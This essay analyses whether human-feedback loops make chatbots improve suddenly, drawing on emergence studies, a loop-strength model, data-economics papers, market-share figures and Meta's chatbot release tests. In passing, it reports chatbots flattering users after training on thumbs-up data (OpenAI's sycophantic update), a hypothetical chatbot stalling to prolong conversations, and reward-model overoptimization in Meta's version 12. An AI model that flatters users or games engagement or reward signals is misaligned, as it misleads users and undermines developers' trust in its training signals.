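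*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, just as the 20-turn conversation succeeds only if every answer is good. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same family of models improved smoothly. When they used more test questions, they found that even small models scored slightly above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of benchmarks appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the right option highest.

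Wei and colleagues had noted that strict scoring might hide gradual improvement. In a 2023 reply, Wei argued that strict scoring is often appropriate. A person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use even though it is close.

Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every sudden jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance began to improve from chance only after the prediction error fell below a certain level. This happened even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

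Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is strongest when applied to capability, while Wei's reply is strongest when applied to usefulness. If a conversation helps only when every turn works, its usefulness rises steeply as errors per turn fall, but a developer who tracks those errors can see the rise coming.

### Whether weaker versions give warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, have long disagreed about how much warning people get before a powerful new technology arrives. Their debate is about AI that could transform the economy or escape human control, and human feedback plays little part in it. But they disagree about how much of a system's effect a slightly worse version would have, which also matters for chatbots.

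Christiano expects the slightly worse version to come first, because it is easier to build, and to have almost as large an effect once people start using it. He therefore expects AI to change the world visibly before it becomes extremely powerful. As a concrete test, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. He thinks large leaps happen mostly in areas that have had little investment, such as the game of Go before the AI company DeepMind put a large team on it. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

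Yudkowsky thinks a forerunner can contain nearly all the technology and have almost none of the effect. In a nuclear pile, for example, the reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, and grows if each causes 1.001. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly under power at all. Chimpanzee brains are very similar to human ones, but chimpanzees have built nothing like a power station. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building things, whereas developers try to make every version of a product useful.

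For chatbots, much depends on how varied people's tasks are. The table applies the earlier calculation to tasks of different lengths.

| Length of task | Success at 90% per turn | Success at 95% | Success at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 turns | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 turns | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 turns | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |
| Average of the four | 40% | 52% | 78% |

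Someone who needed only 100-turn tasks would see something like Yudkowsky's threshold. But people will still use a chatbot to answer single questions when it is too unreliable for those tasks. The average success rate across tasks of all lengths therefore rises much more evenly than the rate for long tasks, which supports Christiano's view for a general-purpose chatbot. Yudkowsky's view fits better where most of the value lies in very long tasks, or where each improvement leads to further improvements.

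### The thresholds seen in feedback data

Researchers have found a few sharp changes in how models learn from preferences. For example, Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, and using them to select a chatbot's answers hardly improved the answers. Above that minimum, larger reward models improved faster, but they didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving. That second finding contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results and may be specific to the experiment.

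This threshold is real but very low. At Llama 2's estimated price per comparison, 2,000 comparisons would cost $36,000. The judgements in the experiment came from a large reward model, so the minimum for human judgements could be different. Developers of major chatbots passed any such level years ago, and then saw the slow improvement that most studies of extra comparisons find.

The threshold could still matter if each subject had its own minimum. A chatbot might then improve abruptly in tax law, for example, once it had a few thousand comparisons in that subject. *WorldPM*, the study from the Qwen team, provides evidence against this. Its researchers trained one reward model on votes from all of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and another on votes from its mathematics forum alone. The two models predicted people's general preferences about equally well, so some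 of what a model learns from one subject carries over to others.

The sharp change that Bai and colleagues saw with Reddit summaries depended on the size of the reward model, not the amount of feedback. It occurred somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and they suggested it might have occurred there because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. The trend was much smoother for comparisons of helpful conversation, which are more relevant to chatbots.

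Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, but it raised the scores of their 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no examples. The effect of RLHF on these scores could have changed gradually from negative to positive as models grew.

The most striking case is in WorldPM's main experiment, which used about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. Both answers in a pair addressed the same question, and the one with more net votes was treated as preferred. After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped. At the same moment, the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model's parameters, briefly spiked. No pair appeared twice, so repetition could not have caused the drop. WorldPM calls it a "moment of epiphany" and suggests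 that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences.

If so, the discovery did not show up as a jump in conversation. The researchers also had reward models from different stages of training choose the best of 256 answers from a smaller chatbot. With the 72-billion-parameter model choosing, scores on one test of chatbot answers, AlpacaEval, were highest after only 0.6 million comparisons. On another, Arena-Hard, they kept improving until about 10 million. Both had stopped improving before the loss dropped. (AI models graded both tests, and AlpacaEval's grader tended to favour long answers.)

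Style partly explains why more comparisons did not help on the tests of subjective preference either. Early in training, the reward model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. More data improved its accuracy when the preferred answer was shorter and reduced its bias towards length, but some of the tests still rewarded long answers. Correcting for length and formatting made the largest model look better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but extra comparisons still did not help.

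WorldPM also reported a pattern it called emergent. As the training data grew, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved on none of six tests with objectively right answers. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, and the largest improved on all six. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit well here, because WorldPM measured loss, which gives partial credit. But it tested only three model sizes, with a tenfold gap between the largest two, so the results can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

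These results don't rule out a threshold above the amounts of paid feedback that developers have disclosed. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons are about a ninth of the 12.6 million at which WorldPM's loss dropped, and buying 12.6 million at the same price would cost about $227 million. But any such threshold is unlikely to be a fixed number of paid comparisons, because cheaper data can replace some of them. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained first on the forum votes and then on 7,000 comparisons by annotators chose answers that scored 70.3 on Arena-Hard. Another 7-billion-parameter model, trained without the forum votes on about 100,000 comparisons from a different dataset, chose answers that scored 67.9.

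### ChatGPT's release in November 2022

Many people experienced the release of ChatGPT as a sudden jump in AI, and its adoption was sudden. OpenAI put it online on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number.

Its measured capability rose much less suddenly. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3's score comes from the test's creators, and the others from *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (2023) by Fu, Ou and colleagues.

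| OpenAI model | Available from | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 44% |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 60% |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 65% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT as sold to developers | March 2023 | 67% |

Between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, scores rose by about 9 points a year. At that rate, a model released in March 2023 would have scored about 69%, so ChatGPT's model was slightly below the trend.

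A multiple-choice test misses much of what makes a chatbot good to talk to, but a large gain in conversational quality had also come earlier, with InstructGPT in January 2022. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it described the model as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods on top of a model that had finished its own training in early 2022. The main difference was that trainers now also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. This wider coverage may have made ChatGPT noticeably better at follow-up questions, but nothing suggests that the amount of feedback had passed a threshold.

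Conversational AI probably did become suddenly more useful to ordinary people when OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had sold its earlier models mainly to developers, who paid for each request and often had to word it carefully. ChatGPT was a free website where anyone could type a question and then ask another, so it brought several years of gradual progress to the public at once. It also gave OpenAI a new source of feedback, because millions of people were now rating, correcting and abandoning its answers.

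## When users' feedback could make progress accelerate

The most ambitious version of the jump claim starts from the feedback that a chatbot's users give for free. Better answers attract more use, which yields more feedback, which developers use to improve the answers again. If each round of this user loop improved the answers more than the last, chatbots would improve faster and faster.

### Where the argument comes from

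Several writers state parts of this argument, though none sets out all of it for chatbots. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined the next five years of AI year by year. In the 2022 entry, people dream of assistants that could shop online or build a website for them, and hope that a working app would produce lots of data for training better models. Kokotajlo did not predict a jump from this. In the 2024 entry, most people who want chatbots already use them, and growth has slowed.

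Van Hautte (2024), who co-founded an AI start-up, argued in *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on* that a loop between use and quality can turn a market into a near-monopoly, as happened with Google's search engine. He expected companies with user data to pull ahead before the end of 2024, but admitted that no AI company had yet made the loop work well. *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats* (Interconnects, 2023) similarly argued that companies with users have a lasting advantage through data and habit. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, also used Google Search as a case study, and argued that market power increasingly comes from controlling future flows of data rather than from owning large datasets.

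Most of these are claims about which company will win. A claim that progress will accelerate needs four premises:

1. Better chatbots gain users.
2. Users yield feedback that developers can train on.
3. The feedback improves the chatbot.
4. The improvement brings in new feedback fast enough to outrun diminishing returns.

The first three could all be true of a feedback loop that slows down. Only the fourth is distinctive to this argument, and a small model shows how much it requires.

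### A model of the loop

Let D be the feedback that a developer has accumulated and q the quality of its chatbot. Suppose that each doubling of the feedback adds the same amount to quality, and that each equal gain in quality multiplies the number of users by the same factor:

$$q = a \ln D, \qquad \text{users} \propto e^{cq}$$

The number a measures how much feedback helps, and c measures how strongly people respond to quality. If each user supplies feedback at a steady rate, the stock of feedback grows at the rate

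$$\frac{dD}{dt} = k\,e^{cq} = k\,e^{ca \ln D} = k\,D^{g}, \qquad g = ac$$

where k depends on how much usable feedback each user supplies. The exponent g is the loop strength, the percentage rise in the flow of feedback caused by a one per cent rise in the stock. When g is not exactly one, the solution is

$$D^{1-g} = D_0^{\,1-g} + (1-g)\,k\,t$$

where D₀ is the stock at the start. There are three cases.

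- **Below one:** the stock eventually grows as time to the power 1/(1 − g). Its percentage growth rate, kD^(g−1), keeps falling.
- **At one:** the percentage growth rate is constant, so the stock grows exponentially.
- **Above one:** the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the formula gives an infinite stock after a time 1/((g − 1)r), where r is the growth rate at the start. If g is 1.5 and the stock starts out growing at 100% a year, that takes two years. In reality the developer runs out of users first.

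Quality grows more slowly than the stock of feedback because it depends on the stock's logarithm. When the loop strength g is exactly one, feedback grows exponentially but quality rises only at a steady rate. Quality accelerates only if g is above one.

The loop reaches the threshold when doubling the feedback improves quality just enough to double the users. Doubling the feedback adds a ln 2 to quality, and doubling the users requires a quality gain of (ln 2)/c. The ratio of these two amounts is ac, so the threshold is ac = 1.

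Suppose that doubling the data adds 0.1 to quality, but quality must rise by 0.5 to double the number of users. Then g is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the data grow only as time to the power 1.25. Over a period ten times as long, the developer collects about 18 times as much feedback, rather than the 10 times it would collect with a constant number of users. Each doubling of the time spent collecting adds 0.125 to quality instead of 0.1, so the loop helps, but the acceleration would be too small to notice.

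The amount of feedback per user, k, does not appear in g, so raising it with better feedback buttons cannot turn a loop that slows down into one that accelerates. A developer that got ten times as much feedback from each user would move along the same curve ten times as fast. In the example, it would have about 18 times as much data at any given date, which would raise quality by about 0.4.

### How strong the loop is likely to be

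Nobody seems to have measured g directly for any chatbot, but there is evidence about its parts. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point. If users' feedback worked equally well, the loop would reach the threshold only if the resulting improvement in the chatbot doubled its users, which seems unlikely for a one-point gain. But users' feedback could help more than this where it covers subjects that annotators didn't.

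People seem to move towards better chatbots, although it is hard to tell how much of this movement is due to quality. Google's Gemini app went from 650 million to 750 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Google closing in on OpenAI in AI race* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said each user had also been much more engaged since Gemini 3 launched. But Google can put Gemini in front of people who weren't looking for it. Financial Express' *Beyond the Chatbot* reports that Android users in the United States open Gemini from the operating system twice as often as from its own app.

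Claude is a clearer example because Anthropic has no phone operating system or search engine to promote it. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's monthly users rose from 60 million in December 2025 to 245 million in May 2026 (Business Standard, *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*), but the estimates don't show why people started using it.

Habit, however, makes users less likely to switch when a rival product improves. Interconnects gives a rule of thumb that a product has to be about ten times better before the average user will switch. If that is roughly right, c is small, at least for people who already use a chatbot. Writers who defend the leaders' advantage tend to cite both data and habit, but the two partly conflict, because the stronger users' habits are, the fewer users an improvement attracts and the weaker the feedback loop becomes.

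Not all use produces usable feedback, either. Interconnects looked at collections of prompts that people had shared from ChatGPT and found that, even on a generous reading, only about half were useful for training. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), part of a project with the online marketplace eBay, reviewed the feedback tools in 32 generative AI products. It found that the tools were often hard to discover, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what users would gain by responding. These problems lower k, which slows the loop without changing its strength.

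Biased feedback does more damage because it lowers *a*, and can make it negative. The thumbs-up data behind OpenAI's sycophantic update came from enthusiastic use. *What 2026 looks like* includes a similar failure, in which a chatbot trained to keep people engaged stalls to make conversations longer. A developer in that position gets more use and more data, but a worse product.

The best reason to expect a strong loop is that usage may rise steeply with the last gains in quality. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Is knowledge power?*, an article on when customer data protects a company from rivals, give the example of software that prevents car collisions. Data from a moderate amount of driving might make it 90% accurate, and reaching 99.99% would take far more, but most of the economic value lies in that last improvement. A chatbot that is nearly reliable enough for long tasks could be in the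 same position. The loop strength would then be low for years, rise while small improvements brought in many people, and fall afterwards.

### Why diminishing returns win in the end

Even the assumption that each doubling of feedback adds the same amount to quality is generous. Under the square-root-log law that Aouad and colleagues derived for comparisons, quality is b√(ln D) for some constant b, and the flow of feedback is proportional to e^(cb√(ln D)). The loop strength is the slope of the logarithm of the flow against the logarithm of the stock, which is now

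$$g(D) = \frac{cb}{2\sqrt{\ln D}}$$

This falls towards zero as D grows, so it must eventually drop below one, however strong the loop is at the start. After that, the stock grows more and more slowly in percentage terms.

The loop's strength can take a long time to fall to one, though, because the square root of a logarithm changes so slowly. A loop with a strength of 1.2 at one million pieces of feedback falls to one at about 440 million, which a popular chatbot could plausibly collect. If the strength at one million is 1.5, it doesn't fall to one until about 32 trillion. Under this law, acceleration can't continue forever, but it could last a long time. The number of people in the world limits it much more tightly.

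### What happens when the users run out

Once everyone who will use a chatbot already does, the rate of new feedback stops rising. The total collected then grows by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

The table shows how a strong loop goes through this change, using the simpler formula in which every doubling of feedback adds the same amount to quality. The loop strength is 1.5, the developer starts with one unit of feedback and a collection rate of one unit a year, and the number of users can grow a hundredfold before reaching the limit. The last column shows the same developer with a fixed number of users.

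| Year | Feedback at year's end, with the loop | Doublings that year, with the loop | Doublings that year, with fixed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 65 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 165 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 265 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 365 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The developer runs out of new users a little over halfway through the second year. The burst of progress leaves it with a much better chatbot than it would have had otherwise, but by the third year the chatbot is improving more slowly than in the first. The second year brings as much progress as two years at the first year's rate. AI Impacts would measure that as a one-year jump, far short of the ten years it counts as moderate. A strong user loop would look like an acceleration followed by a slowdown, rather than a discontinuity.

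ChatGPT may not have much room left for such a burst. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* gives it about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, and ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that 200 million of them had arrived in two months, so growth had slowed and then picked up. That total is about a seventh of the world's population. If everyone alive used ChatGPT every week, the flow of feedback would double fewer than three times. If each doubling added one point of reward-model accuracy, the eventual gain would be less than three points.

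Rich countries are closer to the limit than the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* cites an OpenAI report that by mid-2025, three in ten internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT at least once a week.

People can also use chatbots for longer. Sensor Tower projected that Indians would spend 5.8 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 1.7 billion a year earlier. Companies can build chatbots into products that people already use, as Google has done with its search engine. Both raise the limit on feedback, but a loop that relies on people's judgements rather than models' is still limited by the number of hours people have in a day.

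### Critical mass

The user loop can also produce a more literal threshold, an amount of feedback that separates decline from growth. This happens if feedback goes stale and adoption is S-shaped, meaning that few people use a poor chatbot, many join as it becomes useful, and then few are left to join.

Suppose that a developer's stock of feedback, D million items, loses value at a rate of 50% a year, and that users supply new items at a rate of

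$$\frac{125\,D^2}{D^2 + 100^2} \text{ million a year}$$

The numbers are invented to show how the flow depends on D. When D is small, the flow grows with the square of D, so the loop strength is about two. As D gets large, the flow levels off at 125 million a year.

When a chatbot has a stock of 40 million useful feedback items, users add 17 million a year and 20 million go stale, so the stock shrinks. At 60 million, users add 33 million a year and 30 million go stale, so the stock grows until additions and losses balance at 200 million. The tipping point is 50 million. If two chatbots start just below and just above it, the first one's stock approaches zero while the second one's grows to 200 million.

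Developers can also buy feedback. In the model, if a developer buys 5 million items a year, a stock that starts at zero settles at about 17 million. If it buys 5.5 million a year, the stock can no longer settle at a low level and climbs to about 217 million. This nearly thirteenfold increase in the final stock, from buying only 10% more feedback, is probably the strongest argument for a feedback threshold.

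Crossing a sharp threshold doesn't by itself cause rapid growth, however. Just past the threshold, new feedback barely exceeds what goes stale, so the stock takes about 40 years to grow from 17 million to 40 million items. A developer that bought 10 million items a year would achieve the same growth in about four years.

Two stable levels are possible only if the loop strength exceeds one somewhere along the curve, so the critical-mass version needs the same strong response from users as the accelerating version. The tipping point also matters much less for a rich developer, which can pay for enough feedback to pass it, than for a start-up that can't. OpenAI, for example, trained the first ChatGPT on paid feedback, before the product had any users.

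### What economists have found about data loops

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) describes a similar loop for companies in general. In the model, a company uses data to predict which way of producing its goods will work best. Better predictions lead to better goods, which lead to more sales, and each sale generates data.

Data lose value in this model because the best way of producing keeps changing. The share of its knowledge that a company loses each period is

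$$1 - \frac{1}{\rho^2 + \sigma^2\,\Omega}$$

where Ω is the stock of knowledge (the precision of the company's forecasts), σ² measures how much the environment changes each period, and ρ measures how far old conditions persist. The share rises with Ω, so a company that knows more also loses a larger fraction of it. The same could be true of a chatbot, whose old feedback concerns the mistakes of earlier versions and the questions people used to ask.

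When a single company with little data enters an established market, its knowledge can follow an S-curve, growing slowly, then faster, then levelling off. The slow start can become a poverty trap, in which poor goods bring few sales and few sales bring little data. Companies escape by buying data or selling at a loss. Giving the product away in exchange for data is sometimes worthwhile, which fits free chatbots rather well. Under some conditions, however, diminishing returns outweigh the feedback loop between sales and data from the start, so growth slows throughout.

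Diminishing returns eventually dominate in every version of the model where companies use data only to predict, because errors can't fall below zero and some events are impossible to predict. Farboodi and Veldkamp find that data can sustain growth indefinitely in one case, when companies use it for research and each improvement adds permanently to the last. For chatbots, that would mean using feedback to discover better training methods rather than to fit answers more closely to what people like. Even then, growth in their simplest version is steady and doesn't accelerate.

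Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, looked at two companies competing for the same customers. Each product has a value of its own plus the value its maker adds by learning from customers, up to a limit. Suppose the established product is worth 10 by itself and its maker has already added the most it can by learning, which is 5. A newcomer's product is worth 12 by itself, and its maker could add up to 4. Customers would at first get 15 from the old product and 12 from the new one, but the newcomer could eventually offer 16. It may therefore win by charging less until it catches up. A lead in data protects a company only if its rivals can't eventually make a better product with less data.

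Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning that improves a product for everyone from learning that improves it only for the person who supplied the data. Traffic apps learn in the first way, smart thermostats mostly in the second, and chatbots in both. A chatbot that remembers a user is vegan becomes more useful to that user, who is then less likely to leave, but it doesn't improve for anyone else. Van Hautte cites the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the lasting difference between models will be how well they know each user. If Altman is right, much of the value of usage data will lie in keeping customers, and that part adds little to the user loop.

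Chatbots also get less clear feedback from ordinary use than search engines do. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) gives Google Search and Google Maps as rare cases of naturally strong feedback loops, where use clearly shows what people wanted and the system learns from it automatically. Chatbot makers have had to add thumbs-up buttons and choices between two answers to get similar information.

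### One company pulling ahead, or the whole field speeding up

A feedback loop can be strong for one company but weak or absent for the field. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude gives their feedback to Anthropic instead of OpenAI, so the total stays the same. The field speeds up only if better chatbots increase total use, by attracting new users or getting existing users to do more.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, published the closest relative of the loop-strength model. They described an industry of competing model makers and derived a threshold above which any small lead keeps growing until one company has the whole market. In a steady state, where new data exactly replace stale data, their condition reduces to

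$$\theta\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\gamma(1-\alpha) > \delta$$

Here N is the number of companies, θ measures how readily customers switch to a better model, γ(1 − α) measures how much data improve a model, and δ is the strength of the forces that narrow the gaps between companies.

The result is hard to apply to the real industry. Zhang and Zhang define the threshold by how fast companies collect data compared with how fast the data go stale, but that ratio cancels out in a steady state. With their values, the left side of the threshold condition is about 1.6 and the right side is 0.6. That should mean a monopoly, yet they describe their starting case as below the threshold.

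The formula still shows where the loop comes from. The term θ(1 − 1/N) is the market share a company gains by being better than its rivals. If all companies improve by the same amount, their market shares stay the same and none of them gets extra data. This kind of loop could let one company take over the market without speeding up progress across the field.

Farboodi and Veldkamp found a similar contrast. The S-curve, with its accelerating middle, applies to a single small company in a market where every other company has already finished growing. When they simulated an economy of identical companies growing together, knowledge grew quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

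One possible benefit of a monopoly to the field is that it would put all the feedback in one place. If four companies with equal amounts of data merged, the combined company would have four times as much data as each had before. That is two doublings, which would add 0.2 to quality in the earlier example, but only once.

Some "data flywheels" don't improve the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the experience a business gains while building a product on a particular model. Its staff learn the model's weaknesses and how to work around them, which makes it harder to switch to a competitor. The analysis holds the model's quality fixed, so customers could become steadily more attached to a chatbot that wasn't improving.

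### How rivals caught up with ChatGPT

ChatGPT's loss of market share suggests that the user loop did not give the leader a decisive advantage. ChatGPT had far more users than any other assistant, and therefore the most feedback, so such an advantage should have put it further ahead after 2022. Sensor Tower estimates that its share of the global market for AI assistants fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported a similar fall in figures from another research firm, Apptopia, which put ChatGPT's share of app use at 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later.

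ChatGPT's lead is larger in web traffic. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) cites October 2026 figures from the analytics firm Similarweb, in which ChatGPT had 55.7% of visits to generative AI sites, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%. ChatGPT's share had recovered slightly since April, while Gemini's had fallen from about 27.8% in May. These figures exclude mobile apps.

Claude's rise is the hardest case for the loop to explain. In December 2025, ChatGPT had about 17 times as many monthly users. Over the next five months Claude's users quadrupled and ChatGPT's grew by 6%. Van Hautte's forecast for Meta also looks poor. He thought that putting its Llama model in front of more than 3 billion users of WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook could help it pull ahead, but Meta AI had 2.5% of the assistant market in May 2026. (That figure may miss people who use it inside those apps.)

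Diminishing returns explain part of this. When quality depends on the logarithm of the feedback, one more item is worth a/D, so a leader with ten times as much feedback gains a tenth as much from each new item. The investor Martin Casado makes this point in From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data*, an essay arguing that data rarely protect an AI company for long. Under the logarithmic law, a tenfold lead adds a fixed amount to quality, however much feedback both companies have. Under the square-root-log law, it adds less as both totals grow. A lead of ten million items to one million is worth about a fifth more than a lead of ten billion to one billion.

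Rivals can also train their models on the leader's answers, a practice called distillation. This lets them copy what OpenAI's models learned from the human judgements it paid for. Interconnects noted in 2023 that new open models had learned mostly from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4. From the New World points out that every major laboratory soon had a chatbot with ChatGPT's friendly manner, and that OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Copying can also happen by accident, because people post chatbots' answers online and other developers then train on those pages.

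Market share is an imperfect test of the feedback loop, since it also depends on price, advertising, computing power and research. ChatGPT might have lost more market share without its users' feedback. But the figures do rule out a loop strong enough to overwhelm those other factors.

Copying affects the field differently from the leader because it spreads the benefit of one company's feedback to all the others, as if they had pooled part of their data. This helps the weaker chatbots most. But copying creates no new feedback, so faster progress across the field would still depend on people using chatbots much more.

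## What feedback loops in deployed chatbots have produced

A controlled test gives better evidence about a feedback loop than market share does. The developer gives a random group of users a new version of its chatbot, keeps another group on the old one, and compares their behavior. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of such tests, which Meta ran on eight successive releases of a social chatbot.

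The idea of learning from deployment is older than ChatGPT. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) cites a 2019 chatbot that extracted new training examples from its own conversations. In 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, designed to keep learning from conversations with the public. Both were far weaker than current chatbots and are mainly of historical interest.

### One cycle of Meta's loop

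Meta's chatbot plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and company. Meta made 15 versions by fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It tested the first seven mainly in-house, opened the product to the public in July 2024, and released eight more versions by March 2025. Each cycle had five steps:

1. Meta sampled conversations with the current version. It removed private and unsafe material and near-duplicates, reserved at least 10% of the sample for the start of conversations, and let no character supply more than 3%.
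2. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. They also rewrote poor replies and marked needless refusals.
3. Meta trained reward models on the comparisons. It trained smaller models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes.
4. Several models wrote replies to the sampled prompts, and Meta fine-tuned the chatbot on the replies that the reward model scored highest. It then trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning against the reward model.
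5. Versions that passed Meta's internal checks went to about 10% of users for a week, while another 10% kept the old version.

The weekly test had two main measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who used the product at all.

### Eight public releases

The last two columns of the table show how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's, first on prompts from public users and then on prompts from Meta's own testers and annotators.

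| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, public prompts | Preferred, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
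| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both measures by more than the margin of error. If every gain had lasted and built on the one before, the eight releases would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. A one-week test can't show whether the gains lasted, since people may use a product more for a while just because it has changed.

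Not all of these gains came from feedback. Nie and colleagues link version 9's gain in breadth to its ability to draw pictures on request, and version 10's to its ability to offer them unprompted. In a separate test, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5% with the same training data.

The gains show no sign that the feedback loop was accelerating. The first four public releases took 95 days, counting from version 7, and together raised breadth by 8% and depth by 29%. The next four took 151 days and added 12% and 35%. Per month, the gain in breadth fell from about 2.5% to 2.2% and the gain in depth from about 8% to 6%, but the individual results are too uncertain to establish a slowdown.

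### The failure of version 12

Version 12 showed the largest improvement of any version in the reward model's scores for replies to public prompts. But among users who received it, breadth of engagement did not increase and depth fell by 2.9%, which Nie and colleagues attribute to overoptimization. Version 12's win rate on internal prompts had fallen to 43.7%, a warning sign because it meant that the reward model scored the old version higher more often on those prompts.

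Meta then set a limit of 65% on how often the reward model should prefer a new version, with about 60% as the ideal. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but they report 68.1% for version 14 on public prompts. Version 11 had also exceeded 65%, before the limit existed, and both versions were among the most successful. A large gap between the results on the two sets of prompts looks like a better warning sign. The gap was 27 percentage points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But neither rule has been tested much, because only one version clearly failed.

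### How much of the loop ran on users' judgements

Meta used the annotators' comparisons as its main signal because users' reactions were too noisy. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the last reply was likely to be a pleasantry or flattery. They seldom gave one to a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over such questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions fairly well from the activity alone.

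Meta ended up using only two user signals, thumbs-up and whether the conversation continued, and only to help choose examples for fine-tuning. It kept them out of reinforcement learning, where the chatbot could have learned to exploit them, as may have happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update. Annotators provided most of the judgement about the situations users supplied. The feedback loop was therefore only partly closed, since more users would give Meta more conversations to sample but not more annotators.

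The users' conversations were still valuable, especially recent ones. Meta ran reinforcement learning on two copies of the same model, one using prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other using prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the older ones.

Preference comparisons also went out of date. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 picked the preferred reply 73% of the time on September's comparisons of logged conversations, but 57% on October's. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, no better than guessing. Adding October's data to its training raised its accuracy on that month's comparisons to 72% for logged conversations and 64% for those made while chatting. If feedback loses its value this quickly, much of each month's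 collection only replaces outdated data.

### Engagement is not capability

Engagement, or how much people use a product, depends on what they enjoy as well as on what the chatbot can do. After the public launch, Meta's chatbot changed little on most tests of ability. Between versions 8 and 14, its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, rose from 83.2% to 84.5%, and its score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 55.4% to 58.7%. Its score on one programming test fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. Meta was trying only to keep these scores reasonable, not to raise them.

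The clearest improvements in ability came before the launch. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7 and 5.8% in version 8. The share of comparisons in which human judges preferred the model to OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7. Meta got these gains mostly from annotators and in-house testers, without a large public audience.

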